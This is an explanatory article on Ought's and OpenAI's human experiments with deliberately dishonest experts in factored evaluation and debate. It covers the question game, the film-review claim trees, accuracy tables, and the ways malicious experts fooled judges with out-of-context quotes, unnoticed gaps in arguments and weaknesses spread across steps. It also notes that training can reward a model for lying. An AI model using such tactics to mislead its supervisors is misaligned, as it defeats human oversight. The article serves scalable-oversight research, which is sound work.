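# Human experiments with deliberately dishonest workers in factored evaluation and debate

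## Why researchers pay people to argue for wrong answers

Experiments with deliberately dishonest experts test whether a person can supervise somebody who knows more than they do. A judge must pick the right answer to a question without the knowledge needed to answer it. The experimenters tell one expert who has that knowledge to defend the correct answer truthfully, and another to persuade the judge of a wrong one. Researchers at the non-profit Ought, the AI company OpenAI and New York University ran experiments of this kind between 2019 and 2023. They used the dishonest expert to stand in for an AI system that knows more than its human supervisor and misleads them.

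Ought's 2019 trials are a simple case. A judge had to say what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it, and each gave the judge an answer. One was honest. The other, whom Ought's reports call "malicious", tried to trick the judge into choosing a plausible wrong answer. The judge could question both experts, and the malicious one could lie in reply about anything except the review's wording, because the rules allowed only genuine quotations.

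### Paying for answers that the judge cannot check

In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research of late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. They expect this to go badly because it rewards lazy and incorrect answers, as long as they look fine.

A real physicist might hold out for a while from professional pride, but we can't count on that from a machine-learning model. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model produces an answer, somebody scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. If the score measures how good an answer looks, training yields answers that look good. Barnes and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI experiment where this had already happened on a small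 scale. An agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip that the human evaluator watched.

Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes both hired people and trained models as experts who care only about their score, whether the score is money or a reward signal. Some tasks are easy to score fairly. Anyone who knows the rules of the board game Go can count the territory at the end. Advice on whether to have laser eye surgery is harder to score, because the consequences may take years to show and the patient lacks the expert's knowledge.

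The step from people to machines runs in both directions in Barnes and colleagues' reasoning. If laypeople can find a mechanism that makes human experts give helpful answers, developers can use a similar one to train models on tasks that no human can check. If laypeople can't, training such models will probably be hard too. (How well a person stands in for a capable model is a question in its own right.)

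### Factored evaluation and debate

The researchers tested two procedures, both based on the observation that a judge who can't assess a whole answer can often assess a small piece of it.

Factored evaluation checks an answer by splitting the check into small questions, each judged by someone who sees only that part. In the eye surgery example, the patient can't tell whether "yes" or "no" is the better advice, or perhaps even which of two lists of relevant factors is better. But the patient can ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, read the posts, and reward the expert whose answer matches them. Enough answers like this show which list is better, and that list helps the patient choose between "yes" and "no".

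Ought's experiments with human participants worked roughly as follows. Two experts read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, and gave opposite answers on whether it could have worked. A judge who had never read the article asked for the best argument that the first answer was better than the second, then asked how strong that argument was. A new judge saw only that second question and the experts' two answers to it, and could ask further questions. The process ended when a judge could choose between the answers without asking a question.

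Debate was the first of the two ideas to be published. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the paper describes as an empirical claim.

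"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches, because each agent picks the line of argument most likely to win. The judge can therefore learn something about the whole tree of possible arguments from a single path through it, at least when both agents play well. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game.

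In a mathematical version of debate, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If someone gives it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two opposed debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

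Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and after about thirty rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. This assumes that Bob can always tell which half contains the error. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

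In debate the judge usually reads the entire exchange before choosing, while in factored evaluation no one person sees all the work. Ought (2020) names this as the main difference between its own method and debate, and it also affects how many people an experimenter has to recruit. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, but Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a tree of thirty questions needs thirty different people, since each must lack the others' context.

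### Why the first participants were people

The designers of both procedures wanted machines to act as the experts, but the machines weren't ready. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the debate proposal, said that language models weren't yet good enough for the task. The first machine test therefore used no language. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. To test arguments in words, OpenAI built a website where two people who could see a photograph of a cat or a dog argued about it to a third person who couldn't.

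Ought gave the same reason a year later, saying that most of its experiments used human participants because machine-learning systems were not advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. Its own attempts at automation support this. One system, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-2, broke trivia questions into parts, looked the parts up on Google and combined what it found. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. It could hardly have defended a false reading of an album review under questioning. Researchers have since run debates with language models as the debaters.

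Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that the field shouldn't wait for better models before studying debate, because much of the uncertainty concerns the judge, who is human. If two people take the place of the two machines, debate becomes a social science experiment that a psychologist or an economist can run without knowing any machine learning. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a person secretly plays the computer, although in these experiments the substitution isn't secret.

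Irving and Askell most wanted to learn whether people are good enough at judging. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. If the judge's ability were above some threshold, the judge could follow arguments they would never have come up with alone, but below it, the debaters would do best by playing on the judge's biases. Irving and Askell said this was only an intuition, and that it was unclear which side of the threshold people are on.

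### Why one expert has to lie

Researchers assign a debater to lie when they test debate with people. In the training that Irving and colleagues had in mind, no agent is told to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and the hope is that both will tell the truth because honest arguments win. But people may be inclined to honesty where a trained model would not be, so two human debaters who chose their own sides might never show the judge a lie. Assigning the sides at random ensures that the judge sees one. If the honest debater then beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model that learned to play the game as well as possible would become honest.

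Researchers need people to argue for wrong answers on purpose because experts' accidental mistakes can make a flawed procedure look reliable. Suppose judges using a procedure catch nineteen wrong steps out of twenty, and the one they miss always involves an unfamiliar technical term. The procedure looks excellent when an expert errs at random. But a dishonest expert who has noticed the pattern will hide every planted error (a false claim or faulty step put in on purpose) behind such a term and win every time.

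Training can exploit the same gap even if no one is looking for it. A model tries many answers, one of them happens to be a falsehood that judges accept, and the algorithm makes such answers more common. Training has then rewarded lying, even if the model had no wish to deceive. As Irving and Askell point out, a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best. The role of training also explains why Barnes, in her conversation with Filan, put so little weight on any single debate. A win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms, and a model learns to raise them by training on many debates.

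Ought began using adversaries partly for a practical reason. In its earlier experiments, participants split a task into pieces and carried them out, and the trees of subtasks became extremely large. One remedy was to explore only the branches an adversary chose, with the adversary winning if the decomposition failed there. Ought noticed that this was close to factored evaluation. In March 2019 it switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers, which is often easier than finding them, as in Sudoku.

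The dishonest workers also have to be good at lying. Irving and Askell stress that the question is whether the *winning* strategy is honest, since with debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them had practised lying. Experts in a field may be practised only at telling the truth. People can also give themselves away. In the photograph game, a judge could ask each debater to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. An AI system might not find this hard. Weak liars and telltale signs both make an unsound procedure more likely to pass, so a failed test is more credible than a passed one.

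In August 2020, OpenAI sought stronger opposition by publishing *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited outsiders to attack the protocol's rules. It offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, and Barnes raised the possibility of prizes for dishonest debaters who won.

### How the experimenters know who is right

Developers would want to use these procedures on questions whose answers nobody can look up. But an experiment on such a question would be useless, because no one could tell whether the judge had chosen well. Experimenters therefore create an artificial gap in knowledge by choosing questions whose answers they and the experts know but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

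Letting only the experts read a text is an easy way to create such a gap between them and the judge. Barnes and colleagues tried texts too but settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful understanding and little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. They preferred physics partly because the concepts themselves confuse the judge. This seems the more demanding test, because a well-chosen quotation can close the gap that a hidden text creates but won't give the judge an understanding of a concept like buoyancy.

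Only some questions with known answers are suitable. Irving and Askell require that the false answer be plausible, that no debater can write out a complete proof within the length limit, and that the judge has something to check. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless because the judge couldn't check their claims, which is why a rule against false quotations matters so much in the text games. Some physics problems were unsuitable because Barnes and colleagues found, while constructing the dishonest case, that the question was underspecified and a reasonable person could defend another answer.

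Judges' accuracy is compared with random guessing. The ice cube puzzle allows three outcomes, but the judge chooses between the two that the debaters defend, so a guess is right half the time. The same is true in consultancy, a comparison condition in which one expert argues unopposed for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges who score 50% have done no better than guessing, and judges who score well below that would have done better to ignore the experts and guess. Someone who guesses in twenty trials has about a 6% chance of getting fourteen or more right, so 70% accuracy in an experiment that small is weaker evidence than it looks.

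## Ought's question game with one honest and one malicious expert (2019)

Ought developed its question game after trying to have groups answer questions in small pieces. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, most on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each of the seven to ten participants worked on fragments of a problem, usually for no more than 90 seconds at a time. Groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few. The time limit also made participants frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write, and the 2019 game used a limit of this kind.

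### From answering in pieces to checking in pieces

Ought switched in March 2019 partly because of the size of the trees and the relative ease of checking answers, but it also had reasons related to machine learning. If a trained model already gives good answers, people gain little by rebuilding them from fragments. They need a way to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

Splitting up a task also yields only demonstrations of the task done properly. These would be enough for a model that could copy them exactly, but a model that falls short has to learn which of its imperfect attempts are better. Suppose the task is to list the nouns in a sentence. A group that splits up the answering has to produce the list, while a group that splits up the checking might have to judge whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. That judgment can be used as a reward in training.

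### The rules

A game about a Pitchfork album review went as follows:

1. The first judge received the root question, which was what the reviewer thought of the album, and two answers to it. One came from the honest expert and one from the malicious expert, and the judge didn't know which was which.
2. The judge could pick an answer at once or put a question to the experts. Each judge could ask up to six questions and read at most 650 characters.
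3. Both experts answered each question. A different judge, who saw only that question and the two answers, had to decide which answer was honest, and could ask further questions in the same way.
4. The answer that the new judge picked went back to the judge who had asked.
5. Every line of questioning had to end with a judge who chose without asking anything. The answers then passed back up until the first judge could choose at the root.

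The ban on false quotations also covered false claims about where a quotation appeared in the text, so a malicious expert couldn't present a remark from the opening paragraph as the reviewer's closing verdict.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, described the experts' instructions after a talk in 2019. The honest expert was to read the text and "try to be as accurate and honest as possible". The malicious expert won by tricking the judge into choosing an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole text. This last condition is important for album reviews because reviewers are often ambivalent, and without it a malicious expert could have defended a merely debatable reading.

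Ought rewarded malicious experts for fooling the judge but did not yet reward honest experts for winning. Stuhlmüller said that Ought should do so in the long run, but for the moment relied on people to do the right thing. The game therefore tested whether judges could recognise an expert who was assumed to be honest, but couldn't test whether the prospect of a reward makes an expert honest.

Stuhlmüller's demonstration, on whether Project Habakkuk could have worked, shows how the questioning can end well. One argument is that the science television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat from the project's mixture of ice and wood pulp. Further down the tree, the question is whether the programme's makers doubted that the idea would work at full scale. One expert quotes a remark about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes the makers, who had built a small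 boat, doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The last judge can choose correctly between these replies without knowing anything else about the plan.

### How one wrong verdict reaches the root

The same structure can carry a mistake upwards. In this invented example, Anna, the judge at the root, asks one question, which goes to Ben. Ben then asks one question, which goes to Clara.

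| Judge | Question | Honest expert's answer | Malicious expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | What does the reviewer think of the album? | It is a disappointment after a good debut. | It is the band's best album so far. |
| Ben | Does the reviewer think the band has improved? | No, it has lost what made the debut good. | Yes: "They have never sounded so sure of themselves." |
| Clara | Is that sentence praise? | No. The next line is "Certainty doesn't suit them." | Yes. The reviewer also calls the drumming "superb". |

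All the quotations in the example are genuine. Clara, working quickly, treats the word "superb" as decisive and picks the malicious answer, which says the sentence was praise. Ben reasonably concludes from this that the reviewer thinks the band has improved. Anna hears this from Ben and chooses "the band's best album so far".

Anna and Ben both reasoned sensibly from what they received. Neither of them saw the line "Certainty doesn't suit them", because only the answer that Clara picked went back up the tree. Anna could still have reached the right answer by using another of her six questions, for example to ask how the review ends, since a wrong verdict low in the tree does most damage when the judges above it have no other evidence.

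### Sixty participants and no accuracy figure

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. The previous year's SAT sessions had used about 50 hours in two months. But Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on reading comprehension. Its standard was that judges should consistently pick the honest answer, even against a malicious expert who is very strong or has many advantages.

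Rohin Shah explained this standard in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Human players may never find the best deception, so Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert advantages the honest expert lacked. If judges had won under those conditions, that would have been strong evidence that the procedure rewards honesty.

Ought gave no accuracy figure for the game, then or in its later accounts, so readers can't tell how often the honest expert won, how many games finished, or whether judges did better than guessing. The accuracy figures in Ought's 2020 report come from a different experiment, on film reviews. The useful evidence from the game is Ought's description of what went wrong as people played it.

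### Four ways of questioning the experts

Ought had expected players to work out for themselves which questions expose a liar, once they had rules and feedback and were trying to win. Players found some interesting tactics, but many suited only the game's particular rules and the Pitchfork reviews, and would have been little help to somebody asking about eye surgery. Ought singled out four strategies that it thought worth developing.

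Erol Can Akbaba's strategy, claim validation, was to split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each, and for arguments about whose evidence was better. In the invented example, "a disappointment after a good debut" contains one claim about the debut and another about the new album. A judge who asks for evidence on both is harder to distract with a remark about the drumming. Someone still has to decide what each piece of evidence means, and Clara failed at that step.

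Liam Donovan proposed "malicious credences" (a credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability). The judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of each answer are likely to mislead, and what evidence would most help the judge to update. A malicious expert has an incentive to misstate the probabilities, so the judge can't rely on them alone. Asking which parts are misleading seems more useful, since it lets the honest expert warn Clara that the sentence about sounding sure reads differently in context.

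Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask which procedure to use to decide between the two answers, and then follow that procedure. The malicious expert can recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer, and a new judge then has to choose between two procedures. That may be easier than choosing between two accounts of a review the judge hasn't seen, because sensible ways of reading a review don't change much from one album to the next.

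In factored justification, another of Saunders's ideas, each answer starts with a complete argument, laid out as a hierarchy in a standard format, and the judges check the two arguments. Fixing the arguments in advance should make it harder for a malicious expert to invent a new defence each time a judge asks an awkward question. Mati Roy devised a similar method called factored explanation. Ought also used arguments in a fixed format in its film-review experiment.

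Ought thought none of the four was enough on its own. It concluded that a few people needed to give strategies sustained attention, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Shah took the difficulty as a sign that the people who supervise AI systems will need training. The malicious experts were probably no better prepared, since there is little reason to think occasional play taught them the best ways to deceive.

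### Losing by accident

Malicious experts sometimes won without a clever lie, because someone else made an ordinary mistake. A judge might misread a question and select the wrong answer, or a participant might misunderstand the text and return a wrong answer. Skill and training don't entirely prevent such mistakes.

Judges' errors matter more as a tree grows. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the root verdict is right only if every judgement below it is right. With three judgements, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Clara, the root verdict is right about 86% of the time. With 43 judgements, that falls to about 11%. This calculation is pessimistic, since a judge can sometimes recover from a bad answer below, but an error rate that is tolerable for one judge may not be tolerable for a whole tree.

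Ought's remedy was ensembling, which means having several judges answer the same question and combining their answers, here by a vote. If each judge is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a tree of 43 judgements then ends correctly about 73% of the time. Ensembling with three judges needs three times as many judgements, and the gain shrinks if the judges tend to make the same mistake, which a malicious expert may be able to arrange.

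Ensembling would also have made the results easier to interpret. When a malicious expert wins against a single judge, the cause could be a flaw in the procedure or the judge's momentary inattention. A win against several judges who have read the answers properly is better evidence of a flaw in the procedure. Looking back in 2022, Ought described a broader version of this problem in its early experiments on splitting up reasoning. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Ought's findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

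### Trees that did not finish

Checking answers in pieces also produced very large trees. If the root judge asks six questions and every judge below also asks six, the tree has 42 subquestions after two layers and 258 after three. In practice judges could stop earlier, but there is no verdict until the root judge has chosen.

Ought gave an extreme example that had run for over two months without reaching a verdict on the root question. Participants had asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments, an average of about nine each. The method requires that each judge not know what the others have seen, which is hard to ensure when people work on the same tree so many times.

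Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and yield to each other's answers on the other branches. If Anna had asked six questions about the album, the experts might have agreed to dispute only whether the band had improved. Ben would then have judged that question, and the other five would have needed no judges. A path three layers deep has three subquestions, compared with 258 in the full tree.

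The Alignment Newsletter likened this shortcut to debate. Both have the weakness that the honest expert must recognise which branch contains the decisive falsehood. If the honest expert concedes that branch and disputes another, the malicious answer can win without any judge examining the lie. The rule also requires the malicious expert to cooperate in choosing the path.

After these trials, Ought stopped relying on players to discover strategies by trying to win. Instead, its staff would devise strategies they expected to work beyond reading comprehension and test how well people carried them out, starting with trees only one layer deep.

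## Ought's step-by-step test of true and false claims about film reviews (2020)

For its next experiment, Ought had experts write out their arguments about film reviews in full before any judge saw them. Each judge assessed a single step of an argument. Judges couldn't ask questions, so the argument trees stayed small. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues.

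### How an expert built a claim tree

For each trial, Ought picked a random review from film critic Roger Ebert's website. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, called the root claim, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by building a claim tree with the root claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim.

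One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. In simplified form, the tree had these subclaims:

- The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
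- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The root claim was false.

Another expert read the same review and added rebuttals to each step. These could show that the review didn't support the root claim or a subclaim, or that the first expert had taken a quote out of context. But every rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, with no explanation added.

When the root claim was false, the dishonest expert built the tree and the honest expert rebutted it. When the claim was true, they swapped roles. So the judges saw part of one argument, with quotes against it, instead of choosing between two rival answers as they had in the question game.

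Ought made three versions of every tree. At depth 0, a judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw quotes for and against it. The depth-2 version put subclaims between the quotes and the root claim, which split the argument into separate steps. The tree about the banned film has five steps. In four of them, quotes support a subclaim, and in the fifth, the subclaims together support the root claim. The average tree had 4.2 steps.

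Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote the claims and built the trees. Their instructions were to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Ought therefore didn't think its results applied to a broad range of claims. It also warned that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones. If they did, judges may have rejected some false claims only because the expert had argued poorly.

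### What each judge saw

A judge at depth 1 saw 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttals, from a review that might be 5,000 characters long, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given those quotes. Judges of a subclaim at depth 2 answered the same kind of question. Judges of the final step saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Other judges decided whether the subclaims were true.

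Every judge answered with a credence between 0% and 100% and wrote a short explanation. Ought collected 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a question game in which judges could read a similar amount, 650 characters, but could also ask about anything that puzzled them. Judges of a claim tree had to guess when they found a quote ambiguous.

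As in the earlier game, Ought had difficulty keeping judges ignorant of the rest of the tree, because it had few participants and many of them assessed more than one step of the same tree. Ought avoided this overlap where it could, asked people whether they had seen anything that might sway them, and threw out their judgements if they had. No one saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of the same tree.

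### From credences to a verdict

At least four people judged each step that Ought analysed, and the average at depth 2 was 7.5 people per step. Ought combined their credences by taking a percentile, and counted the step as valid if the result was above a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, because a quarter of the way along the three gaps between these numbers is three quarters of the way across the first gap. By the same method, the 50th percentile, or median, is 25%, and the 1st percentile is 10.3%, just above the lowest credence.

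A low percentile mainly reflects the views of the most sceptical judges. One reason to choose it was that participants tended to believe what they read. Ought found that their average credence was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false, so a plain average would have accepted more of these claims.

Ought then combined the steps using what it called a "weakest-link" rule, which accepted a root claim only if the judges accepted every step in its tree. The reasoning is that an argument from genuine quotes to a false conclusion must contain at least one invalid step, so a dishonest expert's false claim fails if the judges catch even one.

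This makes it harder for true claims to pass. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time (an invented figure) and their errors are independent. An argument with four sound steps would then pass only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

As in the question game, errors do more damage in larger trees. Ought hoped eventually to show that a depth-5 tree could settle more kinds of claim than a depth-2 tree. If each claim rests on three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps. At the same error rate, a sound argument of that size would pass about three times in a million. To restore the 66% pass rate, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 290.

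The rule can also be too lenient. If each of four steps independently has a 70% chance of being sound, every step clears a 50% threshold, but the chance that all four are sound is only 24%. A dishonest expert could exploit this by spreading a weakness over several steps, so that no judge sees a serious flaw.

### The headline result and how Ought chose its settings

Judges who saw only the root claim couldn't tell whether it was true. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose one or the other, they were right for 20 of 51 claims. Because judges couldn't tell true from false using the claims alone, any success at greater depth had to come from the arguments.

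Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that are accepted), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct). Precision mattered most to Ought, because low precision means that false claims are being accepted. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

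| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false claims. Its accuracy was 0.69, a modest improvement on the 0.51 that someone would have scored by rejecting every claim without reading anything. Almost everything the procedure accepted was true, but it rejected more than half of the true claims.

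However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which can make results look better than they are. At depth 0, the judges had no information, yet the search found a setting with perfect precision because two true claims and no false ones happened to meet the threshold. The depth-2 result is harder to dismiss. If Ought had fixed that setting in advance and the judges had been guessing, a gap of at least 10 to 1 in favour of the true claims would have occurred in fewer than one in 500 experiments. But Ought chose from a grid of percentiles and thresholds, and nobody can say how much of the gap comes from that choice.

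Ought acknowledged this and listed pre-registration, or fixing the analysis beforehand, among the things to do next time. It had set a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for the threshold to be useful. It also adjusted the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment and didn't collect the same number of judgements for every step.

### How much the settings matter

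Ought published the depth-2 figures for three other settings.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Raising the threshold from 23% to 29% at the 1st percentile lost only one true claim, so the best result doesn't depend on one exact threshold. But at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, which looks like a natural choice in advance, precision fell to 0.60, meaning two in five accepted claims were false. If the judges had been guessing, a difference that large between true and false claims would have occurred about one time in six.

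These settings test for different things. If four judges give a step credences of 20%, 80%, 85% and 90%, it fails at the 1st percentile, because one judge strongly objects, but passes in the other two rows. A step with credences of 40%, 60%, 70% and 80% passes in the first two rows, because no judge objects much, but fails in the last, because the typical judge isn't confident.

This choice mattered because the judges often disagreed. Ought had expected that using several judges per step would smooth out occasional mistakes, but the judges' credences for the same step varied widely. Some true claims looked obviously true to nearly everyone, but no false claims looked as obviously false. The experts who wrote the false claims thought they were much more obviously false than the judges did.

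The scatter helps to explain why the 1st percentile worked best. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgements, and at that setting a single very low credence could lead to the whole claim being rejected. Credences that low were more common in trees for false claims. When Ought took the 25th percentile for each step, 9 of the 25 false claims had at least one step below 25%, compared with 1 of the 24 true claims. Judges could sometimes see that a step was bad, but the other 16 false claims had no step below 25% by this measure.

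Adding subclaims made no clear difference. In the fitted results, judges did slightly better at depth 2 than at depth 1, where they went straight from the quotes to the root claim, but Ought said it couldn't tell from the data whether the difference was significant. The comparison also slightly favoured depth 2, because judges of its final step could read up to 600 characters and depth-1 judges only 400, though some of the extra text was standard wording. This result matters more for factored evaluation than the overall accuracy does, because the method depends on arguments being easier to check when they are split into smaller steps.

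Some of Ought's figures are inconsistent, though not in ways that alter any conclusion. Ought restricted its analysis to the 49 trees that had at least four judgements for every step, and its description of the data gives 49 trees at every depth. Yet the fitted results cover 51 trees at depths 0 and 1, and 49 at depth 2. The two extra trees, one for a true claim and one for a false claim, could change the depth-1 accuracy by at most about 0.03. Ought also lists nine false claims that passed at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. But a precision of 0.60 with 12 true claims accepted means that only eight false claims passed, since nine would give a precision of 0.57.

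### Two false claims that passed

Ought then examined each false claim on its list to see why judges had accepted it. In one tree, the root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two genuine quotes, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes will naturally think of teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties.

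Ought described the trick with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review. Then:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

In words, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true for somebody who has read only the quote, and less than 10% likely for somebody who has also read the review. The expert can make such a claim without misquoting the review, by choosing a sentence whose meaning changes in context. Irony and figures of speech work well because a judge without the context will tend to take them literally.

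The honest expert needed a short quote to undo this impression, but the review didn't contain a good one. Several remarks suggest that the activists are too old for high school, including one that a member is a college graduate. But the remarks are scattered through the text, and a quote about one member is weak evidence about the rest. In other trees a slightly longer quote, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough, but the limit was 200. A rebutter who could write freely could have explained in one sentence that the reviewer calls them kids because they behave like kids.

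The claim about the film banned in China went wrong in a different way. Its subclaims are that the reviewer stresses the film's politics and that the reviewer is excited to see the film spread. A reader can easily combine these and wrongly conclude that the reviewer is excited to see the politics spread, which is not in any subclaim. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people.

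Ought doesn't name the film, but Ebert's 1994 review of *To Live* is a likely match. Ebert says the film earned its director, Zhang Yimou, a two-year ban but is playing all over the world. He finds it exciting to see such films emerge from China and calls them "history being written, celebrated, and mourned". He describes Zhang as standing apart from political currents. If this was the review, the rebutter had some relevant lines to quote, but a judge would still have had to work out what those lines implied about the argument.

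Gaps in an argument are harder to notice than errors. The judge of that final step saw four relevant subclaims, all of which might be true, and had to ask exactly what would make the root claim follow from them. Nothing on the page prompted that question. The honest expert couldn't prompt it either, because the flaw was that none of the subclaims covered what the reviewer was glad about, and the review contained no passage the expert could quote to show this.

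Ought thought that overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed. It also blamed overly complex steps in eight, with both problems present in seven. Even after the argument was split up, individual steps could still require judges to weigh fine differences in wording or work out how a rebuttal bore on the evidence. Ambiguous or figurative evidence played a part in three trees, and poorly chosen rebuttals in two. In three trees, Ought decided on reflection that the root claim wasn't necessarily false, though it had counted each as a successful lie.

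Restricting rebuttals to quotes favoured whoever had built the tree, because that person could write subclaims in their own words while the opponent could only point at the text. This should have helped true claims to pass, since the opponent was then the dishonest expert. When the claim was false, the restriction held back the honest expert, which was the more serious problem because Ought cared most about keeping false claims out. These nine cases are also weaker evidence against factored evaluation itself, because a version that let honest experts explain themselves might have stopped some of them.

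### Why true claims failed

At the same setting, the procedure rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought doesn't list dishonest rebuttals among the common reasons. In eight cases, the expert who built the tree had made a mistake, such as wording a claim badly or giving too little evidence for it, that contributed substantially to the rejection. In three of those eight, the expert had written a subclaim that was too specific. Under the weakest-link rule, a judge who rejects a subclaim rejects the whole argument, even if the root claim needs only a milder version of that subclaim.

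Six of the true claims rested on evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Reviewers often show what they think of a film without stating it. Ought quotes a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one petty cruelty after another, including a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. Somebody who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence shows much of this, so the praise is lost when the paragraph is cut into 200-character pieces.

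Ought expected larger trees to help, since an expert with more subclaims could explain how the details add up. But more subclaims mean more steps at which a sound argument can fail, so larger trees would also have needed more reliable judges. Ought suspected that part of the disagreement between judges came from an unclear task, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

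### The proposed fixes

The change most relevant to dishonest experts was to let a rebuttal be a full claim, with its own supporting quotes and its own rebuttal. The honest expert could then have written that nothing in the tree about the banned film shows what the reviewer was glad about. Dishonest rebutters could also have used this format to attack true claims with plausible objections, so the change would have needed its own test. Ought also wanted several people to check each root claim before anyone built a tree for it, and wanted claims to be written independently of the trees.

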